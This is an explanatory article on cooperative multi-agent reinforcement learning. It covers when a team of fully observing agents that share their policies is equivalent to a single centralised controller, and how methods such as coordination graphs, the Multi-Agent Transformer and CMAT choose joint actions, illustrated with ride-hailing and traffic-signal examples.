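# The Fully Observable Centralised-Controller Assumption in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and When It Is Practical

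## Teams of learning agents and what each of them can see

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, choose their own actions and learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents may be cars, traffic signals, ambulances or warehouse robots. Much of the research simplifies the problem by assuming that every agent has access to what all the others observe, that those observations together give a complete picture of the situation, and that every agent knows the rule by which the others choose their actions. This assumption has no settled name, but "full sharing" describes it well enough. A team that satisfies it is equivalent to a single controller that sees everything and chooses every agent's action.

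Some real operators can run their fleets with one central controller that has access to the full state, and others cannot. An example with two cars and two waiting riders is enough to explain the terms that distinguish them.

### One dispatcher, two cars

In this example, a straight road runs nine kilometres from west to east. One car is at kilometre 0 and another is at kilometre 5. One rider waits at kilometre 3 and another at kilometre 9. Each car travels one kilometre a minute and can carry one rider. For now, a single dispatcher directs both cars.

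Reinforcement learning treats the dispatcher's job as a loop. Each step begins in a state, which is everything about the present situation that matters for the future. Here the state is where the cars are, who is still waiting and who is on board. The dispatcher picks an action by telling each car which rider to head for during the next minute. The state then changes, and the dispatcher receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A sensible reward here is minus one for every rider who spends that minute waiting. A policy is the rule that determines the action in each state, and learning means finding a better policy.

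What counts as better is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come. Most work uses a discounted return, in which later rewards weigh less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the dispatcher sends each car to the rider at its own end of the road. The west rider waits three minutes and the east rider four, so the undiscounted return is −7. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is −6.15. Now suppose the dispatcher sends the east car to the west rider, who is two kilometres away. That rider waits two minutes, but the west car has to drive the whole road to reach the east rider, who waits nine. The return falls to −11, or −8.03 with discounting. The problem is nontrivial because the west rider is the nearest rider to both cars.

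A value function estimates the return in advance. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return a policy can expect from that state onwards, and the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Under the good plan the opening state is worth −6.15, and the state one minute later is worth −4.61. The two numbers fit together, because one minute with two riders waiting costs 2, and −2 + 0.9 × (−4.61) comes to −6.15. Learning algorithms exploit exactly this fit. Q-learning, the best known of them, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, and after each step corrects it:

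$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha \Bigl( r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b) \Bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $b$ is any action available there, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the program's estimate for the good opening order is −8, its estimate for the next state is already right, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The bracket then comes to −6.15, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to about −7.8. Amato (2026) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for a single decision-maker who sees the full state, these estimates converge to the true values if the program keeps exploring and gradually lowers the learning rate. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table.

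A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. Many of these methods pair the policy, called the "actor", with a "critic", a learned value function that estimates how well the policy is expected to do. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method of this kind, limits how much the policy can change in one update.

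The underlying formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor or a fixed number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. When the decision-maker receives only an observation, a partial or noisy sign of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Past observations then matter too. For example, a dispatcher whose map leaves out the last kilometre of the road benefits from remembering that someone called from there five minutes ago.

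### The dispatcher leaves

If a separate program in each car replaces the dispatcher, there are two agents, and their joint action is the list of what both do in a given minute. With two riders to choose from, there are four joint actions, and the number doubles with each car added. Both programs receive the same reward, minus one for each rider still waiting, regardless of which car caused the wait. This shared reward makes the problem cooperative. If each car earned its own fares instead, the east car would have a reason to take the nearer rider, and the cars would be competing.

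Here, a car "sees" something when the information reaches the program that chooses its next move. The three standard models of a team differ in what each agent knows when it acts.

| Model | What each agent knows when it acts | What its policy turns into an action |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent MDP (MMDP) | The full state | The present state |
| Multi-agent POMDP (MPOMDP) | Everything that any agent has observed and done so far | The team's joint history |
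| Decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) | Only its own observations and actions so far | Its own history |

In the MMDP, which Craig Boutilier formulated in 1996, each car has a live map of the whole road, both riders and both cars. Each program can work out that the east car should pass up its nearest rider, because the map also shows the west car three kilometres from that rider.

In the MPOMDP version, each car sees three kilometres in either direction and radios everything it observes to the other. The west car sees the road up to kilometre 3, and the east car sees kilometres 2 to 8. Both programs now have the same information, but it leaves out the last kilometre, where the east rider is standing. Sending the east car to the west rider is the same poor choice as before, but it looks right because that car is one minute closer. The best the team can do is keep a belief, which is a probability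 for each state that its joint history allows. If people often call from the eastern end at this hour, the belief may make a rider there likely enough to keep the east car where it is.

In the Dec-POMDP the cars have no radio. If each car can see four kilometres, together they cover the entire road. The west car sees the west rider. The east car sees both riders but not the west car, which is five kilometres away. The nearer rider is the natural choice for the east car if there is no west car, and the farther rider if there is one. The east car's observations are the same in both cases, so its program must make the same choice in both. With a radio, the east car could detect the west car, and the problem would become an MMDP. Without one, some authors call the problem a Dec-MDP, because the team's observations jointly determine the state although each agent holds only a part.

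The missing information also makes the best policy harder to compute. According to Amato, the worst-case time to solve a problem with a fixed number of steps is polynomial in the problem's size for an MDP and essentially doubly exponential for a Dec-POMDP, because the search in a Dec-POMDP must cover what every agent should do after every history it might encounter.

The first two models specify what the agents know but not who decides. As Amato points out, a team in an MMDP may have one controller that issues the joint action, or separate agents that each observe the same state and choose their own actions. He proposes separate names for the two versions, though these have not become standard. An operator with perfect information about its cars can therefore still choose whether one controller directs them all or each car decides for itself.

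### Learning together, acting apart

A team can also have more information while it learns than it has on the road. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where one computer holds the positions of all the cars and riders and can let any part of the learning program read them. Execution, the use of the finished policy, takes place on the road. The reward is an example of information needed only in training, since the learning algorithm uses it to judge policies but a trained car can drive without it.

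Three regimes follow, and the field knows them by their initials.

Under centralised training and centralised execution (CTCE), one policy takes in every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions, both in training and in deployment. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) introduced a current example, the Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), in *Bridging MARL to SARL* (the initials stand for multi-agent and single-agent reinforcement learning). CMAT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to compress all the agents' observations into a single vector. It refines that vector over several rounds into what is called a consensus, then produces all the agents' actions at once, each conditional on the consensus. Zhao, Gao and Li train the whole model with PPO, as if it were one agent.

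Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common regime in research. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information in the simulator, but afterwards each car runs its own policy on its own information. Many CTDE methods use a central critic, which scores the team's situation from everyone's observations during training and is not needed afterwards. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent-Chained Policy Optimization, which treats the team's simultaneous decision as if the agents chose in a fixed order. For example, the east car's program takes into account the probabilities with which the west car's policy picks each rider, without knowing which one it picked. When both cars see the full state, the east car can compute those probabilities exactly from a copy of the west car's policy. Otherwise, it has to predict them from its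 own history with an extra network.

In fully independent learning, or decentralised training and decentralised execution (DTDE), agents share nothing during training or execution. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent method and treats the others as part of the environment. Independent PPO (IPPO) is the standard example. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), each agent has its own policy and value function and trains both on its own observations. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. Early in training, the west car wanders, and the east car learns that it is usually worth going for the nearer rider. Once the west car has learned to fetch that rider itself, this lesson is out of date. Amato notes that the estimates in independent Q-learning may never converge.

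Authors do not apply these labels consistently, so the information each agent receives when it acts is a safer guide than the name of the regime. Amato observes that many people classify the Multi-Agent Transformer, CMAT's forerunner, as CTDE, although its agents need one another's observations and choices to act. He also notes that the usual implementations of IPPO let all the agents share one network during training, which is not strictly independent. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "centralized training" means this kind of shared network, into which each agent feeds only its own observation.

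More information also does not guarantee a better result from a given training run. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares nine methods from the three regimes, and no regime does best on all the measures, which include the team's return, the tasks completed and how often agents get in each other's way. A controller with all the information can ignore what it does not need, so its best policy is at least as good as that of a team that sees less, but training may not find that policy.

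### What full sharing asks for

Zhao and colleagues state the assumption that each agent has access to the observations and policies of all the others, which they say is equivalent to a central controller with complete information. In the terms above, this is an MMDP in which the agents also share their policies.

Shared policies matter even when both cars have the complete map. Suppose both cars are at kilometre 6, halfway between the riders. Two plans are then equally good, and in either one each rider waits three minutes. If each car's program chooses between the plans by its own coin toss, half the time both cars go the same way. One of them then arrives after the rider has gone and has to drive six kilometres back to the other rider, so the riders wait twelve minutes in total instead of six. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement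 learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the Pareto-selection problem, in which several joint policies are optimal but a mixture of them is not. A fixed rule, such as sending the car with the lower number plate west, solves it only if each car can count on the other to follow the same rule.

Researchers disagree about how often a real operator can meet the assumption. Zhao and colleagues call the fully shared setting "far from a corner case" and name ride-hailing dispatch, traffic signal control, warehouse robots and emergency fleets as places where one operator sees the global state and directs everyone. Matsunaga and colleagues write that central control generally does not suit power grids, traffic signals or the management of large fleets, because there are too many joint actions and the communication overhead is too high. Both lists include traffic signals and,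 more or less, fleets of cars. Neither group tests its claim in the settings it lists. Both run their experiments on video games and simulated robots, where the full state is easy to obtain.

Whether a fully observable centralised controller is practical depends on the system. Observations must cover everything relevant to the decision and reach the controller before they are out of date. The controller must be able to choose every agent's action before the situation changes, and the agents must carry out those actions. A taxi company with two cars and a booking app probably meets these conditions on a quiet afternoon, but not once a rider flags down a car from the kerb or a driver declines a trip.

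## Why full sharing turns many agents into one controller

The full-sharing assumption leaves out many teams. Zhao and colleagues exclude teams whose members must act on their own information, teams that cannot see the whole situation even when they combine their observations, and teams whose members have different rewards. This leaves systems run by a single operator. The four examples they give include ride-hailing dispatch and emergency fleets.

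The proof that such a team is equivalent to a single controller is short, and going through it step by step shows which conditions the equivalence depends on.

### From the team to the controller

Take an MMDP with $n$ agents. In state $s$, agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $\mathcal{A}_i$, and the picks together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ and the reward $R(s,a)$ depend on the state and the joint action, and it makes no difference to either of them who chose which part. So the same states, transitions, rewards and discount factor also describe an ordinary MDP for one decision-maker, whose set of actions is the product

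$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_1 \times \mathcal{A}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_n .$$

Now suppose the agents already have policies, and agent $i$ picks $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. The controller can copy the team by using the policy

$$\pi^C(a \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \cdot \pi_2(a_2 \mid s) \cdots \pi_n(a_n \mid s).$$

In every state, each joint action is then exactly as likely under the controller as under the team. The probability of a whole history is a product of such terms,

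$$\Pr(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots) = b(s_0)\, \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, T(s_0, a_0, s_1)\, \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \cdots$$

where $b$ gives the probability of each starting state. Every factor is the same in both cases, so every history is equally likely in both cases, and the same history earns the same rewards. The expected return is therefore identical, and the controller can do anything the team can do.

The controller can also do more than a team whose members choose independently. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two drivers at a junction who can each go or stop. Half the time, a controller can let the first driver go and make the second stop, and the other half it can do the reverse. To match this, drivers who choose independently and go with probabilities $p$ and $q$ need $p(1-q) = \tfrac12$ and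 $(1-p)q = \tfrac12$. The first equation requires $p$ to be at least one half and $q$ to be at most one half. But then $(1-p)q$ is at most one quarter, so no pair of independent policies can match the controller.

### From the controller back to the team

Conversely, separate agents can reproduce a controller that follows a fixed rule $f$, where $f(s) = (f_1(s), \dots, f_n(s))$ gives one joint action for each state $s$. If every agent has a copy of $f$ and observes $s$, each can compute the whole joint action and carry out its own part. The parts fit together because every agent computes the same joint action. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines full observability as implying that each agent can execute the same centralised policy.

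The merged MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whose value equals the highest value that any joint policy of the team can reach (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

Agents can also reproduce a controller that randomises, but they must share a random seed as well as the rule. Their random number generators then produce the same number $z$ between 0 and 1 at each step. Every agent lists the joint actions in the same order and assigns each one a part of the interval whose length equals its probability under $\pi^C$. The team takes the joint action whose part contains $z$. At the junction, the first driver goes if $z$ is below one half, and otherwise the second driver goes. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a common signal that every agent receives, and compare the signal to the pose of a traffic policeman. The pose can be useful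 even if it doesn't depend on the traffic, because both drivers see the same one.

Some real controllers lack this freedom. In CMAT, once the observations are fixed, the network draws each agent's action independently, so it could not represent the junction policy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and suggest drawing the consensus vector at random to address it. In their analysis, a consensus vector with $d$ possible values lets the controller represent any mixture of up to $d$ independent joint policies, and the junction policy needs two. The restriction does not rule out optimal behaviour, since a fixed rule is enough for that, but it limits what the controller can try while learning.

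The equivalence covers learning as well as acting. Lee, He and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that all see the state, the joint action and the common reward. Each agent can run ordinary Q-learning over joint actions by itself, and every agent's table converges to the optimal values. If the agents also start from the same table and use the same learning rates, every update uses the same numbers, so their tables stay identical and the team runs $n$ copies of one learner.

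If the tables start out different, they converge to the same values but can disagree slightly along the way. When two joint actions are equally good, a slight disagreement is enough for the cars to follow different plans.

### Two cars, two riders and a coin

Two equally good plans, like those of the two cars halfway between their riders, pose a coordination problem. Boutilier (1996) studied this problem in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, where he examined how far single-agent methods carry over to teams. Suppose cars A and B earn the team 10 if they go to different riders, whichever car goes where, and 5 if both go to the same rider.

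Both programs know all four values, and better sensors would not help them choose. If each program tosses its own coin, the team earns on average

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 10 + \tfrac14 \cdot 10 + \tfrac14 \cdot 5 + \tfrac14 \cdot 5 = 7.5 .$$

A single controller earns 10 because it picks one plan and issues both halves. The separate programs also earn 10 if they follow the same tie-break rule, such as the one based on number plates. Larger teams can fix an order for all joint actions in advance and choose the tied action that comes first.

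Sharing policies has to mean sharing such a rule, because having the other car's probabilities may not be enough. If B tosses a fair coin, both of A's options are worth 7.5, so B's probabilities don't help A choose. Suppose instead that each car goes west with probability 0.6 and each program has the other's probabilities. For either car, going east is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, and going west is worth 7. Both programs switch to east, and the team earns 5. If they then respond to each other again, both switch to west. To get out of this loop, both cars need to follow one joint policy, with a shared random draw if that policy involves chance. Garrido-Merchán points out more generally that merging the agents into one MDP preserves the optimal value but does not give separate agents a way to reach it.

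Some research assumes full observation without a common policy. Matsunaga and colleagues adopt Boutilier's model, but each of their agents samples its action from its own policy, so the agents observe the same state without being one controller.

Boutilier considers both having the designer impose a common convention and having the agents learn one. He can treat each state separately because the value of a joint action, $Q(s,a)$, already includes everything that follows from it, provided the team goes on coordinating. Each state then becomes a small one-off game like the one with the two riders, and the agents need a convention only where the best joint actions tie. With two cars, even a crude learning rule works. The cars toss coins until they happen to split up, then repeat that split whenever the same state recurs. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so on average the cars fail once before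 they settle.

Agents that do not know each other's choices can also go wrong without any tie. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents have three actions each and receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A controller that chooses joint actions picks the one that pays 10. Suppose instead that each agent learns only from its own actions and payoffs while its partner tries all three actions at random. Action 0 then pays (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or −3.33 on average, action 1 pays −4.67, and action 2 pays 1.33. Action 2 looks best to both agents, and independent Q-learners that start from these averages end up with 4. A tie-break rule does not help because there is only one best joint action. The agents in Lee and colleagues'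 setting avoid this problem because they also record their partner's actions, so the 10 has its own table entry instead of being averaged with a −20.

### The conditions behind the proof

In practice, the equivalence requires more than shared observations and policies. The proof also assumed that all agents have a common reward, have the same state at the same moment, and carry out the joint action, and that their pooled observations reveal the state.

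When one company runs the fleet, the agents in a model can share a reward even if the drivers they represent do not. *Triple-BERT* (Zhao and Li, 2025), a study of ride-hailing dispatch, calculates a reward for each driver and adds them all up. The formula counts what customers pay as a gain and what the driver is paid as a cost. This is a good objective for a program that assigns trips for the company, and it gives all the agents the same reward, but the drivers themselves would rather be paid more.

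Timing matters more when each agent computes the plan for itself. Suppose the tie-break rule sends whichever car is further west to the west rider. Car A is at kilometre 6, and car B, driving east, has just reached kilometre 6.1. B's map is up to date, so B assigns the west rider to A and heads east. A's map is a minute old and still shows B at kilometre 5.1, so A assigns the west rider to B and also heads east. Both follow the rule correctly, but the west rider gets no car. A single controller with the old map might choose a poor plan, but it would still send one car to each rider.

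Amato says centralised execution assumes "fast, free, and perfect communication". Where communication is limited, van der Pol and colleagues use a separate model, the distributed MMDP, in which each agent acts on its local observations and on messages from its neighbours. The agents cannot pass on everything they observe, so in general none can work out the whole joint action.

The transition function, for its part, describes what happens after the agents carry out the joint action $a$. If a driver can decline a trip, the controller's order and the drivers' behaviour come apart. Sometimes a change to the model is enough to repair this. Let $\rho(d \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the drivers do $d$ when the controller orders $a$. The controller then faces the transitions

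$$T'(s,a,s') = \sum_{d} \rho(d \mid s,a)\, T(s,d,s'),$$

and its rewards average over $d$ in the same way. If the chance of a refusal depends only on the state and the order, this is still an MDP with one controller, whose orders are merely less reliable. If it depends on something the controller cannot see, such as a better offer on a rival's app, then part of the state is hidden.

The last condition is that the agents' joint observation determines the true state. Zhao and colleagues build this into their notation, where the reward and the next observations depend directly on the current observations and the joint action, with no separate state. Garrido-Merchán gives a test for real systems, which is whether some function maps every possible joint observation to the true state with certainty.

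He applies the test to two rescuers looking for a victim behind one of two doors. Each has a sensor that points to the correct door 80% of the time. The team receives a reward of 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. The sensors are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. So even if the rescuers pool their signals and both sensors point left, the probability that the victim is behind the left door is only 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. Otherwise the sensors disagree, and a joint guess earns nothing on average. The best expected reward from one attempt is therefore 6.4 − 0.4 = 6, compared with 10 if the sensors never erred.

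The rescuers still act as one controller, but with incomplete information, so the problem is an MPOMDP. The proof still works if the joint history replaces the state, because all the rescuers have the same history and can compute the same joint action from it.

Uncertainty about the future does not violate this condition. Nobody knows who will order a car in ten minutes, but the transition function accounts for this by assigning probabilities. The condition fails if a rider is already standing at the kerb and no car or app has registered them, because that rider is part of the present state but missing from the pooled observations.

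### Whether "multi-agent" still means anything

If the conditions hold, it is fair to object that the problem has only one agent and that "multi-agent" is an empty label. Zhao and colleagues concede most of this, writing that with a shared objective and complete information, the boundaries between agents "carry no decision-theoretic content". They claim that merging the agents gives a cleaner way to set up the training. They don't claim that it guarantees a better result, since PPO with a deep network may miss the best policy whether it trains one agent or many.

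The objection is right about what the best policy is. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) starts from the Dec-POMDP and reaches the same conclusion, that once every agent observes the full state, the problem becomes a single-agent MDP whose action has many parts. If each of $K$ agents makes $D$ discrete choices and sets $C$ continuous controls, the single agent's action has $K(D+C)$ parts.

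Dividing the controller into agents is still useful for finding that policy. The same paper applies multi-agent methods to a single agent with a complicated action, because these methods were designed to work out how much each part of a joint action contributed to the reward. The methods also become simpler when a single agent always sees the full state, because they no longer have to make sure that each member of a team can later act on its own observations.

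Merging agents into one controller also leaves fewer records to train on. In *Triple-BERT*, Zhao and Li call ride-hailing dispatch "fundamentally a centralized task" and find that a single-agent method plans better for the fleet as a whole. But with 1,000 drivers, one round of dispatch gives a network shared by all the drivers 1,000 training records, one for each driver, while a central controller gets a single record of the whole fleet. Zhao and Li therefore train in two stages. They first use a multi-agent method to train the lower layers of the network to interpret individual drivers and orders, then train the whole network as one controller.

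A flat list of joint actions also hides symmetry. If two identical cars swap places, the best orders for them swap too, but a learner that treats every joint action as a separate item has to discover this case by case. Van der Pol and colleagues study a more complex symmetry in traffic signals. If the whole road grid and its traffic are rotated by 90 degrees, the best joint action is the old one with the signals' roles exchanged and each signal's action rotated to match. They built networks that respect such symmetries, and these learned from less data than networks that did not. To use these symmetries, a central controller has to know which parts of the state and the joint action belong to which signal.

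## Choosing one action for everyone when the combinations explode

A single controller for a whole team must choose among joint actions, which are combinations of one action per agent, and there can be very many of them. Suppose it runs ten traffic signals, each with four settings, one for each set of directions that can have a green light together. It then has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, joint actions. A computer that evaluates a billion joint actions a second can check them all in about a millisecond. With 20 signals it needs 18 minutes, which is too slow because the traffic changes in the meantime. With 100 signals there are about $10^{60}$ joint actions, and the search would take more than $10^{43}$ years.

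Learning the values is harder than searching through them. The Q-learners in the previous section kept a table entry for every joint action in every state. If a controller resets the ten signals every ten seconds, it needs 121 days to try each joint action once in a single traffic state. A simulator runs faster than real traffic, but it is still too slow to do this for 100 signals.

Practical methods therefore never check every joint action. They assume something about how the agents' choices affect one another, or they accept a joint action that may not be the best.

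### Eliminating one signal at a time

A traffic signal mostly affects the next few junctions. Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, use this kind of limited influence to search exactly. They write the value of a joint action as a sum of smaller functions that each depend on a few agents. They then draw a coordination graph, in which a line joins two agents if some function depends on both. For ten signals along one road, where each junction interacts only with the next, the sum is

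$$Q(a) = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_3) + \dots + Q_9(a_9,a_{10}).$$

The controller starts with signal 10, which appears only in $Q_9$. For each of signal 9's four settings, it finds the best setting for signal 10 and records that setting and its value. This takes 16 lookups and leaves a table with four entries. Signal 9 now appears only in $Q_8$ and the new table, so the controller eliminates it in the same way, again checking 16 combinations, and continues until only signal 1 is left, with four totals to compare. That makes 9 × 16 + 4 = 148 checks. The controller then chooses the setting of signal 1 with the best total and uses the stored tables to find the best setting for signal 2, then signal 3, and so on up to signal 10. The result is the joint action that a search of all 1,048,576 would have found. For 100 signals in a line, the count is 1,588.

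Loops in the road network make this take more computation. If four agents form a ring, eliminating one of them leaves a table that depends on both its neighbours, which had no direct connection before. The induced width is the largest number of agents that any such table covers, and the number of checks grows exponentially with it. On a square grid of 100 signals, eliminating row by row creates tables that cover ten signals, and each elimination checks up to $4^{11}$, or about 4 million, combinations. The whole grid takes at most 420 million checks, or under half a second at a billion checks a second. A square grid of 400 signals would take about 20 days at the same speed. If any car can take any rider, the graph may join every car to every other, and then elimination saves no computation.

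The method also requires less than full sharing. Guestrin and colleagues point out that an agent only has to observe the parts of the state that its own local function depends on, and only exchanges messages with the agents it shares a table with.

Guestrin and colleagues derive the local functions from a model, assumed to be known, of which agents affect which parts of the state. They approximate the value function as a weighted sum of small functions and find the weights in advance with a single linear program. They tested this on a computer network where an agent at each machine decides whether to reboot it. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail, and a reboot loses whatever the machine was running. With 30 machines there are more than $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions. The running time grew linearly with the number of machines for each network layout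 they could solve, and the resulting policies beat two earlier methods in which agents share rewards or values with their neighbours. On one layout, a ring of rings, the more detailed version of the value function made the induced width too large for the computation to be feasible. The search for the best joint action is exact, but it maximises an approximate value, and there is no general guarantee of how good the approximation is.

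### Choosing in sequence

If nobody knows which agents interact, the agents can instead choose actions one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) builds the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) on this idea.

The mathematics behind it concerns the advantage, which is how much better a joint action is than the team's average, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It splits into one term per agent:

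$$A(s,a) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s,\; a_1,\dots,a_{m-1},\; a_m).$$

The term $A_m$ is the change in expected return when agent $m$ fixes its choice, given the earlier agents' choices and while later agents still follow their current policies. The split holds for any order of agents, however they interact, because the intermediate values cancel.

The two cars earn 10 if they go to different riders and 5 if they go to the same one, so they average 7.5 if both choose by coin toss. If car A goes west while B still chooses by coin toss, the average stays at 7.5, so A's term is 0. If B then goes east, the team earns 10 and B's term is 2.5. If B goes west, the team earns 5 and B's term is −2.5. In both cases, the terms add up to the team's total advantage.

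So if each agent in turn picks an action whose own term is positive, the joint action is better than average. Each agent searches only its own actions, so the ten signals consider 10 × 4 = 40 options instead of 1,048,576, and a hundred signals would consider 400.

MAT does this with a type of network first designed for machine translation. An encoder reads every agent's observation, and a decoder produces the actions one at a time, using each action as input for the next. During training, the actions are already recorded, so the network can process all the agents in parallel. When the team acts, the network has to process them in order.

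MAT relates every agent to every other, and Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, found that its time per step grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. To reduce this growth, Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Sable*, replace the transformer's attention mechanism with "retention", in which the influence of earlier entries fades at a fixed rate. The network can then keep a running summary instead of reprocessing everything, as Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) explain in *Oryx*, a later method based on Sable. The summary also carries over between time steps, so Sable can use what the team saw earlier. Daniel and colleagues replaced attention with a different component called Mamba, and matched MAT's performance with computation time that grows linearly with the number of agents.

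### The worse of two equilibria

Because each agent can react to the choices before it, MAT can represent any joint policy, including the random one in which two drivers at a junction take turns. However, training may not find the best policy. Wen and colleagues guarantee that the return does not fall from one update to the next, and that the policy converges to a Nash equilibrium if training reshuffles the order of the agents at every iteration. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone, but several agents changing together might still do much better.

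Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B once:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 1 | −100 |
| Agent 2: B | 0 | 100 |

Both A–A and B–B are Nash equilibria. From A–A, the payoff would drop from 1 to −100 if agent 1 switched alone, and to 0 if agent 2 did. A controller that reads the whole table picks B–B and gets 100.

Suppose MAT lets agent 1 choose first, and its initial estimate of the value is 0. In an early trial agent 1 picks B, agent 2 replies with A, and the team gets −100. The formula above would give agent 1 only its own term, which is −0.25 if both agents still choose A and B with equal probability, because B is then worth 0 on average and the whole game is worth 0.25. But MAT trains every agent on the joint advantage, which is −100 here, so agent 1 becomes much less likely to try B again. It plays A more often,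 agent 2 learns to reply with A, and each payoff of 1 makes them more likely to repeat those choices. Agent 2 rarely gets a chance to learn the right reply to B, so B stays unattractive to agent 1.

This failure depends on bad luck, since the first try at B was equally likely to earn 100. Over many trials, the joint advantage also averages to the correct figure for agent 1, and agent 2 would learn to answer B with B long before agent 1 gave up on it. The failure happens when training uses few trials and an early run of them goes badly.

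Agents that do not see each other's choices can settle on a worse joint action even without bad luck, as in the three-action game in the previous section. Matsunaga and colleagues show that updating the agents in turn does not prevent this. In their game, the team earns 5 if both agents pick A, 10 if both pick B, 20 if both pick C, and −20 otherwise. Each agent initially picks A with probability 0.6. If B and C are equally likely, the expected team reward when the other agent picks A is −5, compared with −14 for B and −12 for C, so both agents move towards A. Matsunaga and colleagues calculated that the agents end with a reward of 5 whether they update independently or in turn, which is the scheme behind MAT's guarantee. With their own method, ACPO, the agents end with 20 because each agent's update accounts for the earlier agents' action probabilities.

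### One summary for the whole team

Zhao and colleagues designed CMAT partly to get rid of the order. An order matters in MAT, and looking for a good one means choosing among $n!$ possibilities, which is 3.6 million for ten agents. CMAT first computes the consensus vector $c$ from all the observations $o$, then draws every agent's action separately:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \pi^c(c \mid o)\, \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a_i \mid o, c).$$

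The network only has to output four probabilities per signal, or 40 for ten signals.

Their theorem on the "argmax collapse" gives a condition under which separate choices are enough. Suppose that, once $c$ is known, the value of a joint action is a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q^i(o_i, a_i, c).$$

Changing agent $i$'s action then changes only the $i$-th term, so each agent can pick the action that maximises its own term, and these choices together form the best joint action. Finding it for ten signals takes 40 evaluations. Neighbours could interact directly in the coordination graph, but here agents affect each other only through $c$, which depends on the observations and not on the actions.

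Few problems fit this exactly, so Zhao and colleagues also bound the loss when the fit is approximate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of the best such sum over all situations and joint actions. The policy that maximises the sum then falls short of the optimal return by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the sum may overestimate the chosen action by $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the best one by $\varepsilon$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ accounts for the same mistake at every later step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is at most 2 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and at most 20 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bound also assumes that the network finds the best sum, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that training will achieve this.

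The bound is weak for the paper's own payoff table. The closest sum with one term per agent is off by 50.25 in every cell. It gives 49.75 for B–B and 50.25 for the cell where agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, so the policy that maximises it picks that second cell and earns 0. CMAT can still learn to play B–B, because PPO trains its policy directly without using this sum, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would.

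Zhao and colleagues expect $\varepsilon$ to be small in problems such as matching, queueing and fleet allocation, where they say agents affect one another mainly through totals like supply and demand, prices or congestion. This is plausible for many cars spread over a city, because each car needs to know only roughly how busy each area is, but less plausible for two robots that meet in a narrow aisle.

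CMAT refines the consensus over several rounds because a good consensus should reflect what the agents will do, which in turn depends on the consensus. A plain average of the observations would also lose too much information. For example, cars at kilometres 4 and 6 have the same average position as cars at 0 and 10, but the best orders for them may differ. In the experiments, using as many rounds as there are agents worked well. Fewer rounds gave a worse consensus, and more made training harder.

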